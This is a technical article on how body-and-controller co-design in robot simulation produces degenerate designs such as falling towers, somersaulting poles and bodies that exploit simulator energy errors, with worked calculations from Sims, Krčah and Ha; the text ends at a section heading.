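# Degenerate body designs found when a robot's body is optimized against a reward

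## Optimizing a body together with its controller, and the first cases from 1994 to 2008

In robotics, a degenerate design is a body that scores well on a task by defeating the task's purpose or by relying on unrealistic physics. Such bodies turn up in co-design, which means optimizing a robot's body and its control program together for the same task. Most co-design happens in computer simulation, where a program can try thousands of bodies that nobody would have the time or money to build. The problem dates back to the start of co-design. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to breed simulated creatures that could walk, and at first he got tall ones that fell over.

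### A simulated robot and its score

A simulated robot is a set of rigid or soft parts connected by joints. Its morphology is which parts it has, how large and heavy they are, and how they connect. The simulator advances time in small steps. At each step, it adds up the forces on every part and computes where the parts move next. The simulator's contact model computes the forces between touching objects, such as a foot and the floor. A simulator may ignore contact between parts of the same body (self-collision), in which case one leg can pass through another.

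The controller, or policy, is the program that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. Today it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than a hundred studies, gives the small example of BipedalWalker, a two-legged figure that has to cross a strip of terrain. Its controller takes in the joint angles, the velocities and a ground-contact signal, and outputs a torque, or turning force, for each joint.

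An episode is one trial of the robot, from its starting pose to an ending condition. Many tasks include a reset rule, which ends the episode early and restarts the robot if, say, its torso drops below a set height. At every step, the simulator returns a number, such as the distance covered since the last step. The reward is the sum of these numbers over the episode, and training the controller means making that sum as large as possible. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which a program runs many episodes and keeps shifting the weights in whatever direction brought more reward. The programmer specifies how to calculate the reward but not how the robot should walk, so training settles on whichever movements make the reward large.

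*Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) gives the standard procedure for running a controller through one episode in a few lines of code: reset the world, let the controller choose an action, advance the simulator, add the reward, repeat until the episode ends, and return the total. The body is designed by hand, and nothing in the loop can change it. Wang and colleagues describe the body in such tasks as "a fixed component of the environment".

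That sounds odd at first, since most people would count legs as part of the walker. But consider what a leg's length does in the simulation. It helps to determine what happens after a given motor command, and no motor command can change it. Gravity has the same two properties. In symbols, the simulator computes the next state as

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, \omega)$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the motor command and $\omega$ the body. If $\omega$ never changes, it may as well disappear into $F$ together with gravity and the friction of the floor. Co-design pulls $\omega$ back out and hands it to the optimizer. In Ha's code this takes one extra line at the top, which rebuilds the robot from a list of body measurements before the episode starts.

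The small change in the code greatly changes what the reward means. Whoever wrote the reward usually had a particular body in mind. Distance covered is a decent proxy for walking when the legs have an ordinary length, because such a robot has few other ways to travel. It becomes a much worse proxy once the optimizer can lengthen the legs.

### Two levels, or one long vector

The most widely used form of co-design nests one optimization inside another. Wang and colleagues write it as

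$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega \in \Omega} R(\pi^*, \omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} R(\pi, \omega)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one body $\omega$, the optimizer searches the set $\Pi$ of possible controllers for the one, $\pi^*$, that earns the most reward with that body. It does the same for other bodies and keeps the body whose best controller scores highest. The design space $\Omega$ is the set of bodies the optimizer may try. The number used to choose between bodies is the selection score, which papers on evolutionary methods call fitness. Here $R$ is both the controller's reward and the body's selection score, although a programmer can also train controllers on one number and choose bodies by another.

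Eight numbers define the BipedalWalker body, a width and a height for each of four leg segments, and each can differ from the original leg by at most 75%. A genetic algorithm searches for better bodies. It starts with random bodies, keeps the ones that score well, and fills the next generation with altered copies and mixtures of them. Reinforcement learning trains a controller for each body, and the score is the distance travelled forward.

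A designer's preference, such as "it should look like something that walks", influences the result only if it is expressed in $R$ or $\Omega$.

The nested form takes a lot of computation because a slight change to the body can make an existing controller useless. Each candidate therefore typically needs training from scratch, and Wang and colleagues note that this often takes days for complex tasks. The formula compares bodies by their best possible controllers, but a real program has only the best controller that training found in the time available. As a result, a body that is easy to control, or that scores without any control at all, can beat a body with more potential.

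The alternative is to drop the nesting. Ha puts the body's measurements and the network's weights into one long vector $w$ and looks for the $w$ with the highest expected reward. The search method is a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. For each entry $w_j$ of the vector, the program stores a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. It draws a population of complete candidates from these distributions, runs every candidate in the simulator, and then moves each mean in proportion to the population's average of

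$$R(w)\,\frac{w_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose $w_j$ is the length of the left shin. If candidates with longer-than-average shins tend to get higher rewards, this average is positive and the mean shin length increases. The arithmetic is the same if $w_j$ is a weight in the network, so the update will lengthen a leg as readily as it will adjust a step, depending only on which raises the reward.

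Wang and colleagues class both this and Sims's creatures as single-level co-design, since Sims's program also bred body and controller together. They describe another variant in which changes to the body are themselves actions. The program first takes a series of design steps, then a series of motor steps with the finished body, and tries to maximize the total reward from both stages. In each of these versions, the body is optimized for the same reward as the controller.

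### When a design is degenerate and when it is only surprising

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. People disagree about exactly what counts, but the falling tower is a clear enough example. It differs from most others in that the gaming lies in the robot's shape.

An unexpected shape is not enough to show that the optimization went wrong. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand stories from researchers who breed programs, robots and virtual creatures by copying, random variation and selection. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and note that it is subjective. They separate cases where the score was a poor measure of the goal, cases where a candidate benefited from a software bug,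 and "legitimate solutions" that went beyond what anyone had foreseen.

In one legitimate case, a research team wanted a six-legged robot to have a large repertoire of gaits so that it could keep walking after damage to its legs or motors. Their program recorded how much of the time each foot touched the ground and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of these values. One combination was zero for all six feet, and the team assumed that no gait would fit it. The program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The flip did not count against the robot because the scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second. The gait was legitimate, though it looks like a trick, because it broke no law of physics and met the team's request for a way of walking without the feet.

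An unusual body design can also work. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, had a program evolve tables that were scored on properties such as a flat top, a stable stance and a low weight. Some had the classic four legs, while one had a flat base with a weight inside it and still worked as a table.

For contrast, Lehman and colleagues also report an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and beat the best known designs by a factor of two, but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. The design obeyed the laws of optics, but the specification left out a limit on thickness that every lens designer takes for granted. A design that depends on such an omission defeats the purpose of the exercise.

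Anyone who calls a robot's body degenerate therefore has to name the intention it defeated or the physical law it broke. A body that is ugly, lopsided or very long-legged is not degenerate for that reason alone.

### Sims's falling creatures

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks. Small neural networks read the creature's sensors and applied torques at its joints, and his program evolved the blocks and the networks at the same time. *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994) describes a version in which the creatures competed with one another. In another version, he bred them for specific behaviours such as swimming, walking and following. The falling creatures come from his work on movement over land.

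Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He was hoping for clever limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and toppled over as soon as the simulation began. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

Growing tall and falling over scored well because a taller body travels farther as it falls. A rigid pole of height $h$ that falls flat without sliding moves its centre of mass $h/2$ to one side. If the program measures speed at the centre of mass, the pole averages $h/(2T)$ over an episode of $T$ seconds, which for ten seconds is $h/20$ per second. Doubling the height doubles the score. The pole needs no controller, so it gets this score from the first generation, when creatures with legs still have more or less random networks and go nowhere. This is an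 extreme case of Lehman and colleagues' general point that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the real goal.

The simulated physics was correct in this case. A standing object has potential energy, which turns into motion when it falls. The creature did no work to gain this energy, because the program placed each body upright at the start of its life, however tall it was. A taller body therefore started with more energy. Using this energy to move defeated the intention that the creature should keep itself moving.

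To remove this energy before scoring, Sims first ran the simulation with no friction and no forces from the creature's own joints until the height of its centre of mass settled at a stable minimum. Any tower that was going to fall therefore did so before movement began to count.

This repair changed neither the score, which was still speed over the ground, nor the design space, which still included tall bodies. But any creature that could stand only by muscular effort now started its trial collapsed and had to get up first, which penalized tall creatures that really walked as well as towers. He could also have made the episodes longer. Over a hundred seconds, the same pole averages a tenth of the speed, while a creature that really walks keeps its speed. However, each evaluation would have taken around ten times as long to compute, and a sufficiently tall pole would still have won.

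After Sims added the settling phase, he got creatures that crawled, hopped and inched along. A few moved by wagging one appendage in the air, which rocked the rest of the body forward. This gait looked strange, but it met Sims's goal because the creatures were propelling themselves rather than falling over.

### Krčah's towers and somersaulting poles

Fourteen years later, Peter Krčah at Charles University in Prague took up Sims's idea with a different simulator and search algorithm. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) adapted a method for evolving neural networks so that it would evolve a robot's body along with its controller. Slides from a talk he gave that September list four tasks: walking, swimming, following a light, and jumping. Only the jumping task went wrong, and it did so in two ways.

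According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Krčah, the first jumping score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly produced sensible creatures, around 15 cm tall, that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, the winner was a tall tower that did not move. If the centre of gravity of a 15 cm creature sits halfway up, a 7 cm jump lifts it to about 14.5 cm. A uniform tower just under 30 cm high already has its centre of gravity at that height, so it would get the same score without moving.

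This score would have been perfectly good for a robot with a fixed body. Write it as

$$R(\pi, \omega) = c(\omega) + J(\pi, \omega)$$

where $c(\omega)$ is the height of the centre of gravity at the start and $J(\pi, \omega)$ is how far the controller manages to raise it. When the body cannot change, $c(\omega)$ is a constant. It adds the same amount to every controller's result, and the controller with the highest $R$ is also the best jumper. Once the optimizer can choose $\omega$ as well, the constant becomes a second source of points, and a cheaper one. The fault was there all along in the scoring rule, but it could do no harm until somebody let the body vary. Sims's measure had a similar hidden term in the energy of the starting pose.

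His settling phase would not have helped Krčah, incidentally. A tower on a firm base has nothing to settle.

Krčah changed the measure to the maximum height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored zero, because its bottom block stayed on the ground. The next results looked like a breakthrough, because some extremely tall creatures had jumping scores nearly ten times higher.

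When he watched them, none of these creatures was jumping. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and began to fall head first, which swung the foot into the air. The program recorded the foot's distance from the ground as the height of a jump because the foot had been the lowest block at the start.

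Under the repaired rule, the score again depended on a dimension of the body. When a pole with a foot at its end turns upside down, the foot rises by roughly the length of the pole, so a longer pole meant a higher "jump", just as a taller tower had before. Krčah had written the new rule to prevent the exploit he had seen. It did, but it also allowed another that scored far higher, because the block to be measured was chosen once, at the start, and the rule ignored where the rest of the creature was when that block rose.

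In 1994, Sims had used a slightly different rule for jumping, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If the program recalculates which part is lowest at every instant, the somersault scores very little, because the head is near the floor when the foot is up. Even under this rule, Sims's own jumpers evolved another way to score, through a fault in how his simulator handled collisions.

Krčah's second exploit was harder to notice than the first. Anyone who looks at a tower standing still can see the problem, but a tenfold gain in the numbers is what a researcher hopes to see. Finding the cause required looking at the creatures, which is why Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to view their simulated solutions regularly. Loopholes can also mislead research on the algorithms themselves. Krčah's talk compared search methods by how many evaluations each one needed to reach a winning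 score on a task. If the score has a loophole, a method that has found only a pole that falls over can be counted as solving the task in such a comparison.

It is hard to say how often degenerate designs appeared in those years. The stories in the collection are the researchers' own recollections, the editors chose them from 90 submissions, and the account of the towers gives no frequency beyond "occasionally". Lehman and colleagues suspect that the most common surprise in the field is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They add that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, so many designs like the towers and poles probably went unrecorded.

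## 2018: a walking agent lengthens its legs, then becomes a tower

At a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, David Ha, a researcher at Google Brain in Tokyo, presented a reinforcement learning experiment that tested whether a simulated robot does better if a program optimizes its proportions along with its controller. The program could adjust only eight leg measurements. When each measurement had to stay within 75% of its original value, the program found longer, thinner legs that scored higher than the original ones. Without the limit, it found a walker so tall that it could reach the end of the course by falling over, much as Krčah's tall, somersaulting poles had earned points by falling ten years earlier.

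### One search over weights and measurements

Ha used two robots from standard collections of reinforcement learning tasks. The Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. Each leg has three parts, and each part has three adjustable numbers (two for its length, one for its radius), for a total of 36. The other robot, BipedalWalker, moves in two dimensions and is seen from the side.

Both controllers are small. The walker's network has 24 inputs, two layers of 40 units and four outputs for motor commands. Its parameter vector holds about 2,800 network weights and only eight leg measurements. The Ant's vector holds about 4,200 weights and 36 numbers describing its body.

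In each round of the search, called a generation, the program draws 192 vectors from its stored means and spreads. It runs each vector for 16 episodes with different random seeds, so the walker faces 16 different terrains. The program scores each vector by its average reward over those episodes, then shifts the means and spreads towards the vectors that scored highest.

The difficulty is to know which way to shift them. Nobody has a formula for how the reward depends on the length of a shin, since a slightly longer shin changes where the foot lands and everything that happens afterwards. REINFORCE gets by without one. Let $\theta$ stand for all the means and spreads, and $\pi(w, \theta)$ for the probability density of drawing the vector $w$. The average reward $J(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$ only through these probabilities, and they do have a formula, because they come from bell curves.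 The slope of the average reward is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = E\left[R(w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(w,\theta)\right]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over every vector that the program might draw. The program estimates this average from the 192 vectors that it did draw, so all the simulator has to provide is their scores. For a mean, working out the last factor gives the rule that lengthens a shin when long-shinned candidates do well. For a spread, it gives

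$$\frac{(w_j - \mu_j)^2 - \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^3}$$

which is positive for a candidate more than one spread away from the mean and negative for a candidate closer in. If extreme values of a measurement tend to earn more than moderate ones, the spread widens, and the next generation includes bodies that are more extreme still.

Each generation takes 3,072 episodes. Ha ran 3,000 generations for the Ant, 5,000 for the walker on nearly flat ground and 10,000 for the walker on an obstacle course. He kept the vector with the best average reward found during training. He points out that the body is set only once per episode, so feedback on it is sparse. This suits a method that needs only the total reward from each episode.

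The agent could not change the density of its materials, its motor settings or its head, which the legs have to carry as a payload. This favours thin legs. A leg part with 26% of its original radius and 170% of its original length has only about 11% of its original mass, if it is roughly a cylinder, and the motor that swings it is just as strong. A real leg that thin might bend or snap, but parts in these simulators are perfectly rigid and never break, so there is no penalty for making them thin. Ha suggests that design firms that want to use the method could add the strength of materials, safety factors and components that malfunction under stress.

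### Higher scores with longer legs

The bodies that Ha describes in detail come from one run per task. He then repeated every experiment ten times.

| Task | Original body, main run | Learned body, main run | Original body, mean of ten runs | Learned body, mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3447 | 5789 | 3139 | 5267 |
| Walker, nearly flat ground | 347 | 359 | 345 | 354 |
| Walker, obstacle course | 313 | 335 | 300 | 326 |

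The ten-run means are more representative than the main run with a learned body, which happened to be the best of the ten on both walker tasks. The learned bodies still had higher means. On the Ant and on flat ground, even the worst run with a learned body beat the best run with the original one. On the obstacle course, one learned body averaged only 292, which was lower than seven of the ten runs with the original body. However, nine of the ten learned bodies averaged at least 300, the usual threshold for solving the task, compared with six of the ten runs with the original body.

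A gain of 12 points on flat ground looks small next to the Ant's, but there was hardly any room for more. According to Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, the official documentation of the task, the robot earns points for moving forward, pays a little for using its motors and gets −100 if it falls. The exact amounts are in the source code. *gmgn 0.4.3*, a library of reinforcement learning tasks in the programming language Rust, includes a port of version 3 of BipedalWalker. Ha used version 2, but the Farama Foundation lists only two changes between them, to a distance sensor and to the speed of video recording. In this code, the reward for an ordinary step is

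$$r = \frac{130}{30}\,\Delta x \;-\; 5\,\Delta|\varphi| \;-\; 0.028\sum_{i=1}^{4}|a_i|$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance the robot's hull (its head) moved forward, $\varphi$ is the hull's tilt in radians, and each $a_i$ is a motor command between −1 and 1. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which trained walkers on a modified version of the obstacle course, gives the same three terms and the same −100 for a fall.

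The hull starts at $x = 4.67$ and finishes at $x = 88.67$, so the course is 84 units long and the progress points for all of it come to

$$84 \times \frac{130}{30} = 364$$

No body can do meaningfully better than that. With the original legs, the walker skipped and scored 347, losing 17 points to tilting and motor effort. With the learned legs, it hopped as if on a pair of springs and lost only 5 points, which cut the loss by about 70% and raised the score by about 3%.

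The obstacle course has stumps, stairs and pits, and the main benefit of learning the body here was speed. With a learned body, the search solved the task in under 1,400 generations, or 12 hours on a 96-core machine. With the original body, it needed almost 4,600 generations and 40 hours. Ha concludes that learning the body makes the controller easier to learn. That may be true, but the learned body also had an easier course to cross, because the obstacles stay the same size when the legs grow. The tallest stump in the code is 28 high, in the units Ha uses for leg measurements. That is 41% of the length of the original leg (68) and 24% of the longer of the two learned legs (118). Long legs also help with real obstacles, so the design is reasonable, but the reduction to 30% of the original time doesn't separate the effect of an easier course from that of easier learning.

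### Measurements at the edge of what was allowed

Ha published the dimensions of the learned bodies. The walker's dimensions could range from 25% to 175% of their original values.

| Leg part | Flat ground: width | Flat ground: length | Obstacle course: width | Obstacle course: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper leg 1 | 25% | 169% | 34% | 174% |
| Lower leg 1 | 25% | 135% | 156% | 173% |
| Upper leg 2 | 25% | 144% | 29% | 163% |
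| Lower leg 2 | 25% | 56% | 27% | 102% |

On flat ground, all four widths shrank to the minimum. On the obstacle course, two of the four lengths came within two percentage points of the maximum, and a third came close. The Ant followed the same pattern. Of its twelve leg parts, nine ended up with a radius between 25% and 35% of the original, seven ended up with a length between 164% and 174% of the original, and only one became shorter.

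A value inside its range, such as the 56%, could be the best length, because the search could have gone further in either direction and did not. A value at the edge shows only which direction increased the reward. The optimizer was still gaining from thinner legs when it reached the 75% limit that Ha had chosen. With a limit of 50%, the flat-ground walker would presumably have had legs half as thick as the original instead of a quarter as thick.

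Ha writes that, on the obstacle course, the thick lower part of the rear leg steadies the robot, and the smaller front leg is used to feel for obstacles, supplementing the distance sensor. These explanations are plausible, but Ha did not test them by, say, thinning the rear leg again. Other runs produced different shapes, including one in which the rear thigh was larger than the lower leg.

None of these bodies is degenerate. They are spindly and lopsided, but they carry the head from one end of the course to the other on their legs, as the task intended. (Ha also tried a bonus for small legs, and on flat ground this drove the lengths down towards their lower limit instead.)

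### What happened without the limit

The limit was a matter of one formula. The search never handles a leg length directly. It works with a number $w_k$ that can take any value, and the program multiplies the original measurement by

$$1 + 0.75\tanh(w_k)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so the multiplier always lies between 0.25 and 1.75. The optimizer can raise $w_k$ without limit, but further increases add less and less to the leg's length. Ha says this usually preserved "the intention and essence of the original design".

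Ha writes in the "Bloopers" section of the project's web page that, without the limit, the optimizer usually lengthened the rear legs early in training so that the robot could tumble further down the map and collect more reward. He then tried $\exp(w_k)$ as the multiplier, which made it easier for the search to find an extremely tall walker that, in his words, "solves" the task by falling over and landing at the exit.

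The two formulas agree at $w_k = 0$, where both leave the body as it was, and soon part company:

| $w_k$ | $1 + 0.75\tanh(w_k)$ | $\exp(w_k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 3.61 | 1.75 | 37.0 |

The longest legs in the limited runs, at about 174%, correspond to a $w_k$ of 2.5 or a little more. Under the exponential formula, the same value would have made them at least twelve times their original length. Adding 0.69 to $w_k$ in that formula doubles a leg of any length, so as a search lengthens a leg, each equal step in $w_k$ adds more length than the last.

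The Bloopers are weak evidence. They consist of a few sentences and two animations, and Ha doesn't give the scores, the leg lengths or the number of runs. His word "usually" suggests that he saw the long rear legs more than once, but we can't tell how often the search ended in a tower. He writes in the main text that the tower lands "at the exit" but in the animation's caption that it lands "near the exit", a difference that can be worth 100 points under BipedalWalker's rules.

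### How long the legs must be

The source code makes it possible to work out what a tower would need. Each of the walker's legs consists of two parts, and each part is 34/30 of a unit long, so the whole leg measures 2.27 units. Suppose that the legs stay straight and the robot tips forward around its feet like a felled tree. Its hull then comes down about one leg's length ahead of where it started. To cover the 84 units to the finish, the legs must be

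$$\frac{84}{2.27} \approx 37$$

times their original length. (The hull's centre sits a little above the hip, which brings the exact answer down from 37.1 to 36.9.) With the exponential multiplier, this takes a $w_k$ of only 3.61. With the tanh multiplier, it is impossible.

Legs shorter than that can still make falling worthwhile. Lengthening the legs by one original leg length moves the hull another 2.27 units in a fall, which adds about 9.8 points. The next table ignores motor effort and the penalty for tilting, which is at most 8 points for a quarter turn.

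| Leg length, as a multiple of the original | Distance gained by falling | Progress points | Fall penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 | −100 | −90 |
| 1.75 | 4.0 | 17 | −100 | −83 |
| 10 | 22.7 | 98 | −100 | −2 |
| 20 | 45.3 | 196 | −100 | 96 |
| 36 | 81.6 | 354 | −100 | 254 |
| 38 | 84 (the finish) | 364 | none | 364 |

With the original body, the penalty for falling is about ten times the largest reward a fall can bring, so falling lowers the score. This remains true up to the limit of 1.75 times the original leg length. But the penalty is fixed, while the reward from a fall grows with leg length. Once the legs are a little over ten times their original length, falling over scores higher than standing still.

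This may explain why the long rear legs appeared early in training. As in Sims's first generations, the controllers are still more or less random, so the robot falls over regardless of its body shape. Many weights must change together before learning to walk improves the score, whereas a slightly longer leg is enough to improve the score of a robot that falls. This holds at every length, so the search can move in small steps from an ordinary leg to a very long one. A good walker still scores higher, at about 350, than a tower that falls short of the finish, which scores at most about 260. But once the search has reached a tower, its body would be very hard to walk with.

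The last row of the table has no penalty because of the order in which things happen. The code in *gmgn 0.4.3* gives −100 if the hull touches the ground or moves back past the left edge of the terrain. If neither has happened, it checks whether the hull's centre has passed the finish line, and if so, the episode ends. The height of the hull makes no difference. With legs 38 times the original length, the pole is 86.1 units long, and when its top passes the finish it is still

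$$\sqrt{86.1^2 - 84^2} \approx 19$$

units above the ground. That is more than eight times the height of the original legs. The episode stops there, with the robot in mid-fall. As far as the scoring is concerned, it never fell.

Even a pole barely longer than 84 units avoids losing the 100 points. The hull's nose sticks out 1.1 units from its centre, but an extra hundredth of a unit of leg keeps the nose off the ground until the centre has crossed the finish line. A tower that falls just short of the line hits the ground and loses the points, so it matters whether Ha's walker landed at the exit or near it.

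After the penalty for tilting, the tower in this example scores about 357 with its motors off. A score of 300 counts as a solution, the walker with its original legs scores 347, and the walker that learned to hop scores 359, so someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect anything.

A larger penalty for falling would not help, because a tower that crossed the finish line in the air would still lose no points. Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 would only affect towers that landed short. Averaging over 16 random terrains normally guards against a robot that can handle only one set of bumps, but it does not help here because the first 9.3 units of ground are always flat. The tower's feet stand in the middle of this stretch, and the rest of the tower passes over everything else, including the stumps and pits of the obstacle course. The tower also has enough time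 to fall. The walker has 1,600 steps on flat ground, which is 32 simulated seconds, and a pole of this height with an initial lean of three degrees falls in about ten.

The estimate of 37 assumes a rigid pole, but Ha's walker had knees and hips. The legs would have to be longer if the knees folded during the fall or the feet slipped. On frictionless ground, the middle of the pole would drop straight down and the hull would land only about half a pole's length ahead, so the legs would need to be about twice as long. The legs could be shorter than the estimate if the robot pushed off or slid forward. The controller's only remaining task is to make the tower fall forwards. Each episode starts with a small random push on the hull, forwards or backwards, and a tower that falls backwards gets −100.

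As with Sims's falling creatures in 1994, the simulated physics is correct and the energy comes from starting the body upright. Sims let each creature collapse before scoring began, but doing that here would put every walker on the ground, good or bad, because an ordinary BipedalWalker cannot stand without its motors. One of the automatic tests in *gmgn 0.4.3* sends the robot no motor commands and checks that the episode ends within 2,000 steps, which for a robot that cannot walk means it has fallen over. Some later work limits height directly. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) ends an episode when the body is more than 2.0 units tall, "to prevent unrealistic vertical extensions".

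The tower defeats the purpose of the task, which is to get a two-legged robot to walk. Ha makes a similar point about a large ball, a body that his eight measurements could not produce. He writes that it could roll forward and easily outperform the best two-legged walkers, but would be no use to a game designer who wants better proportions for an existing character. For that designer, a limit of 75% around the original body is a simple and effective safeguard. The limit is less suitable for anyone who hopes to discover a new kind of body, because it requires a sensible starting body and keeps the search close to it. Ha acknowledges that his method can only tune the existing features of a design and cannot invent new bodies the way Sims's program did.

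## 2013 to 2024: bodies that gained from contact and collision errors

The towers of Sims, Krčah and Ha fell over just as real towers would. Searches have also settled on bodies that scored well by repeatedly triggering small simulator errors that created energy. Most of the reported errors happened when a robot touched the floor or when two parts of the same robot touched. In the best-documented case, published in 2013, a program that evolved soft robots produced tiny bodies that sank into the floor between one time step and the next and moved by shaking.

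### How a simulated floor can return too much energy

A simulated floor often starts pushing on a foot later than a real floor would, because the simulator checks positions only once per time step. The foot can be above the floor at one check and below its surface at the next. One common way to push the foot back out is to treat the overlap as a compressed spring, which pushes harder the deeper the foot has sunk. *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) uses this method in a simulator for two-dimensional soft robots built from square blocks, and provides 32 tasks for testing co-design programs.

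Extra energy can enter through the spring. Pressing a real spring of stiffness $k$ down to a depth $d$ takes $\frac{1}{2}kd^2$ of energy, which the foot supplies by slowing down and the spring returns on the way up. In the simulator, the foot can reach the same depth at full speed because nothing resisted it on the way. The program then treats the spring as compressed, although the foot lost no energy compressing it.

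Take an idealized example without gravity or damping. A 1 kg foot moves down at 3 m/s, so it has 4.5 J of energy. The time step is 0.01 s and the stiffness is 10,000 N/m. In the worst case, the foot is exactly at the surface at one check, where it gets no push, and is 3 cm deep at the next. A spring compressed by 3 cm holds

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 \times 0.03^2 = 4.5 \text{ J}$$

The foot still has its original 4.5 J, so the total is now 9 J. If the spring neither adds nor loses energy after that, the foot leaves the floor at 4.2 m/s instead of 3 m/s. A foot that fell from 46 cm would bounce to 92 cm.

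For any foot of mass $m$ and speed $v$, and any time step $\Delta t$, the worst-case gain relative to the original energy is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}k(v\,\Delta t)^2}{\frac{1}{2}mv^2} = \frac{k\,\Delta t^2}{m}$$

| Mass of the foot | Time step | Depth before any push | Original energy | Added energy | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.01 s | 3 cm | 4.5 J | 4.5 J | 100% |
| 0.25 kg | 0.01 s | 3 cm | 1.1 J | 4.5 J | 400% |
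| 1 kg | 0.001 s | 0.3 cm | 4.5 J | 0.045 J | 1% |
| 0.25 kg | 0.001 s | 0.3 cm | 1.1 J | 0.045 J | 4% |

A foot usually reaches the surface partway through a time step, so it sinks less than in the worst case. Averaged over all possible moments of arrival, the energy gain is a third of the worst case, or 1.5 J for the foot in the example.

The speed cancels out of the ratio, so the relative gain depends only on the stiffness, the time step and the mass. A controller can make the foot land harder or at a better moment, but it cannot change any of these. A program that designs the body can change the mass and, in a soft robot, often the stiffness. Shrinking a foot by 37% in every direction cuts its mass to a quarter, which quadruples the relative gain. An error that hardly matters for the body the programmer had in mind can therefore become a large source of energy when the body can change.

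Controllers can exploit such errors even when the body is fixed. Lehman and colleagues describe robots in the video game NERO that were supposed to learn to walk around walls. A bug in the game's physics engine let them climb the walls with a kind of wiggle, and their controllers evolved to do that instead.

Simulators can also add energy after the foot has sunk in. In Evolution Gym, the program computes the contact force before each step and holds it constant until the step ends. The force is therefore always slightly out of date. It is too weak while the foot sinks and too strong while it rises. For the 1 kg foot and the 0.01 s step, this rule gives the following bounce:

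| Time | Height of the foot | Velocity | Force during the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 0 cm | −3 m/s | 0 N |
| 0.01 s | −3 cm | −3 m/s | 300 N |
| 0.02 s | −4.5 cm | 0 m/s | 450 N |
| 0.03 s | −2.25 cm | 4.5 m/s | 225 N |
| 0.04 s | 3.4 cm | 6.75 m/s | 0 N |

The foot leaves with 22.8 J, about five times the energy it arrived with. At a step of 0.001 s, the same calculation still gives a gain of about 17%, even though the late first push accounts for only 1%. Once steps are short, the error from the outdated force shrinks roughly in proportion to the step and not to its square. (These figures are for the foot in the example. Evolution Gym's robots have different masses and stiffnesses, and the simulator has several safeguards against this kind of error.)

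### Sims's twitching swimmers, grasshoppers and paddles

Sims ran into errors of this sort in 1994, after he had dealt with the falling towers. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation, which assumes that velocity stays constant during each time step. A part that should swing in an arc instead moves in a straight line and ends up slightly too far out. This error matters little for slow movements, but some of Sims's swimmers gained energy from it by rapidly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

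Twitching was better than paddling because Euler's method adds energy faster to quicker oscillations. The energy of a part bouncing freely on a spring grows at every step by a fraction $(2\pi f \Delta t)^2$, where $f$ is the number of swings per second and $\Delta t$ is the time step. With a step of 0.01 s, that is 0.4% per step at one swing per second and 10% at five. Small parts were suited to fast movement because Sims based a joint's maximum strength on the larger cross-section of the two parts it connected. A tiny part attached to a large one therefore had a powerful motor and very little mass to move.

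Sims's jumpers, which Lehman and colleagues compare to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers", used a fault in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air.

In *The Power of Simulation*, an essay on how people interpret Sims's creatures, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles writes that some of them grew paddle-like appendages and moved by striking their own bodies. This cannot work in reality because when a paddle pushes the body forward, the body pushes the paddle back just as hard, and the creature as a whole gains no momentum. Hayles attributes the movement to a bug in how the simulator defined the conservation of momentum. She doesn't say what the bug was, but any rule that made the two pushes unequal would have this effect. For example, if the body received the full push and the paddle only 90%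 of the reaction, every blow would leave the creature with some forward momentum.

The evidence for the paddles is weaker than the evidence for the grasshoppers, because Sims co-wrote the account of the grasshoppers, while Hayles is retelling his work. She quotes his warning that bugs of this kind "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", but the warning does not mention paddles. Sims's web page for his video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), mentions a set of bloopers with "unexpected methods of cheating" but does not list them. Both stories may come from the same bug, since in each a creature moves by hitting itself.

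### Soft robots that shook themselves across the floor

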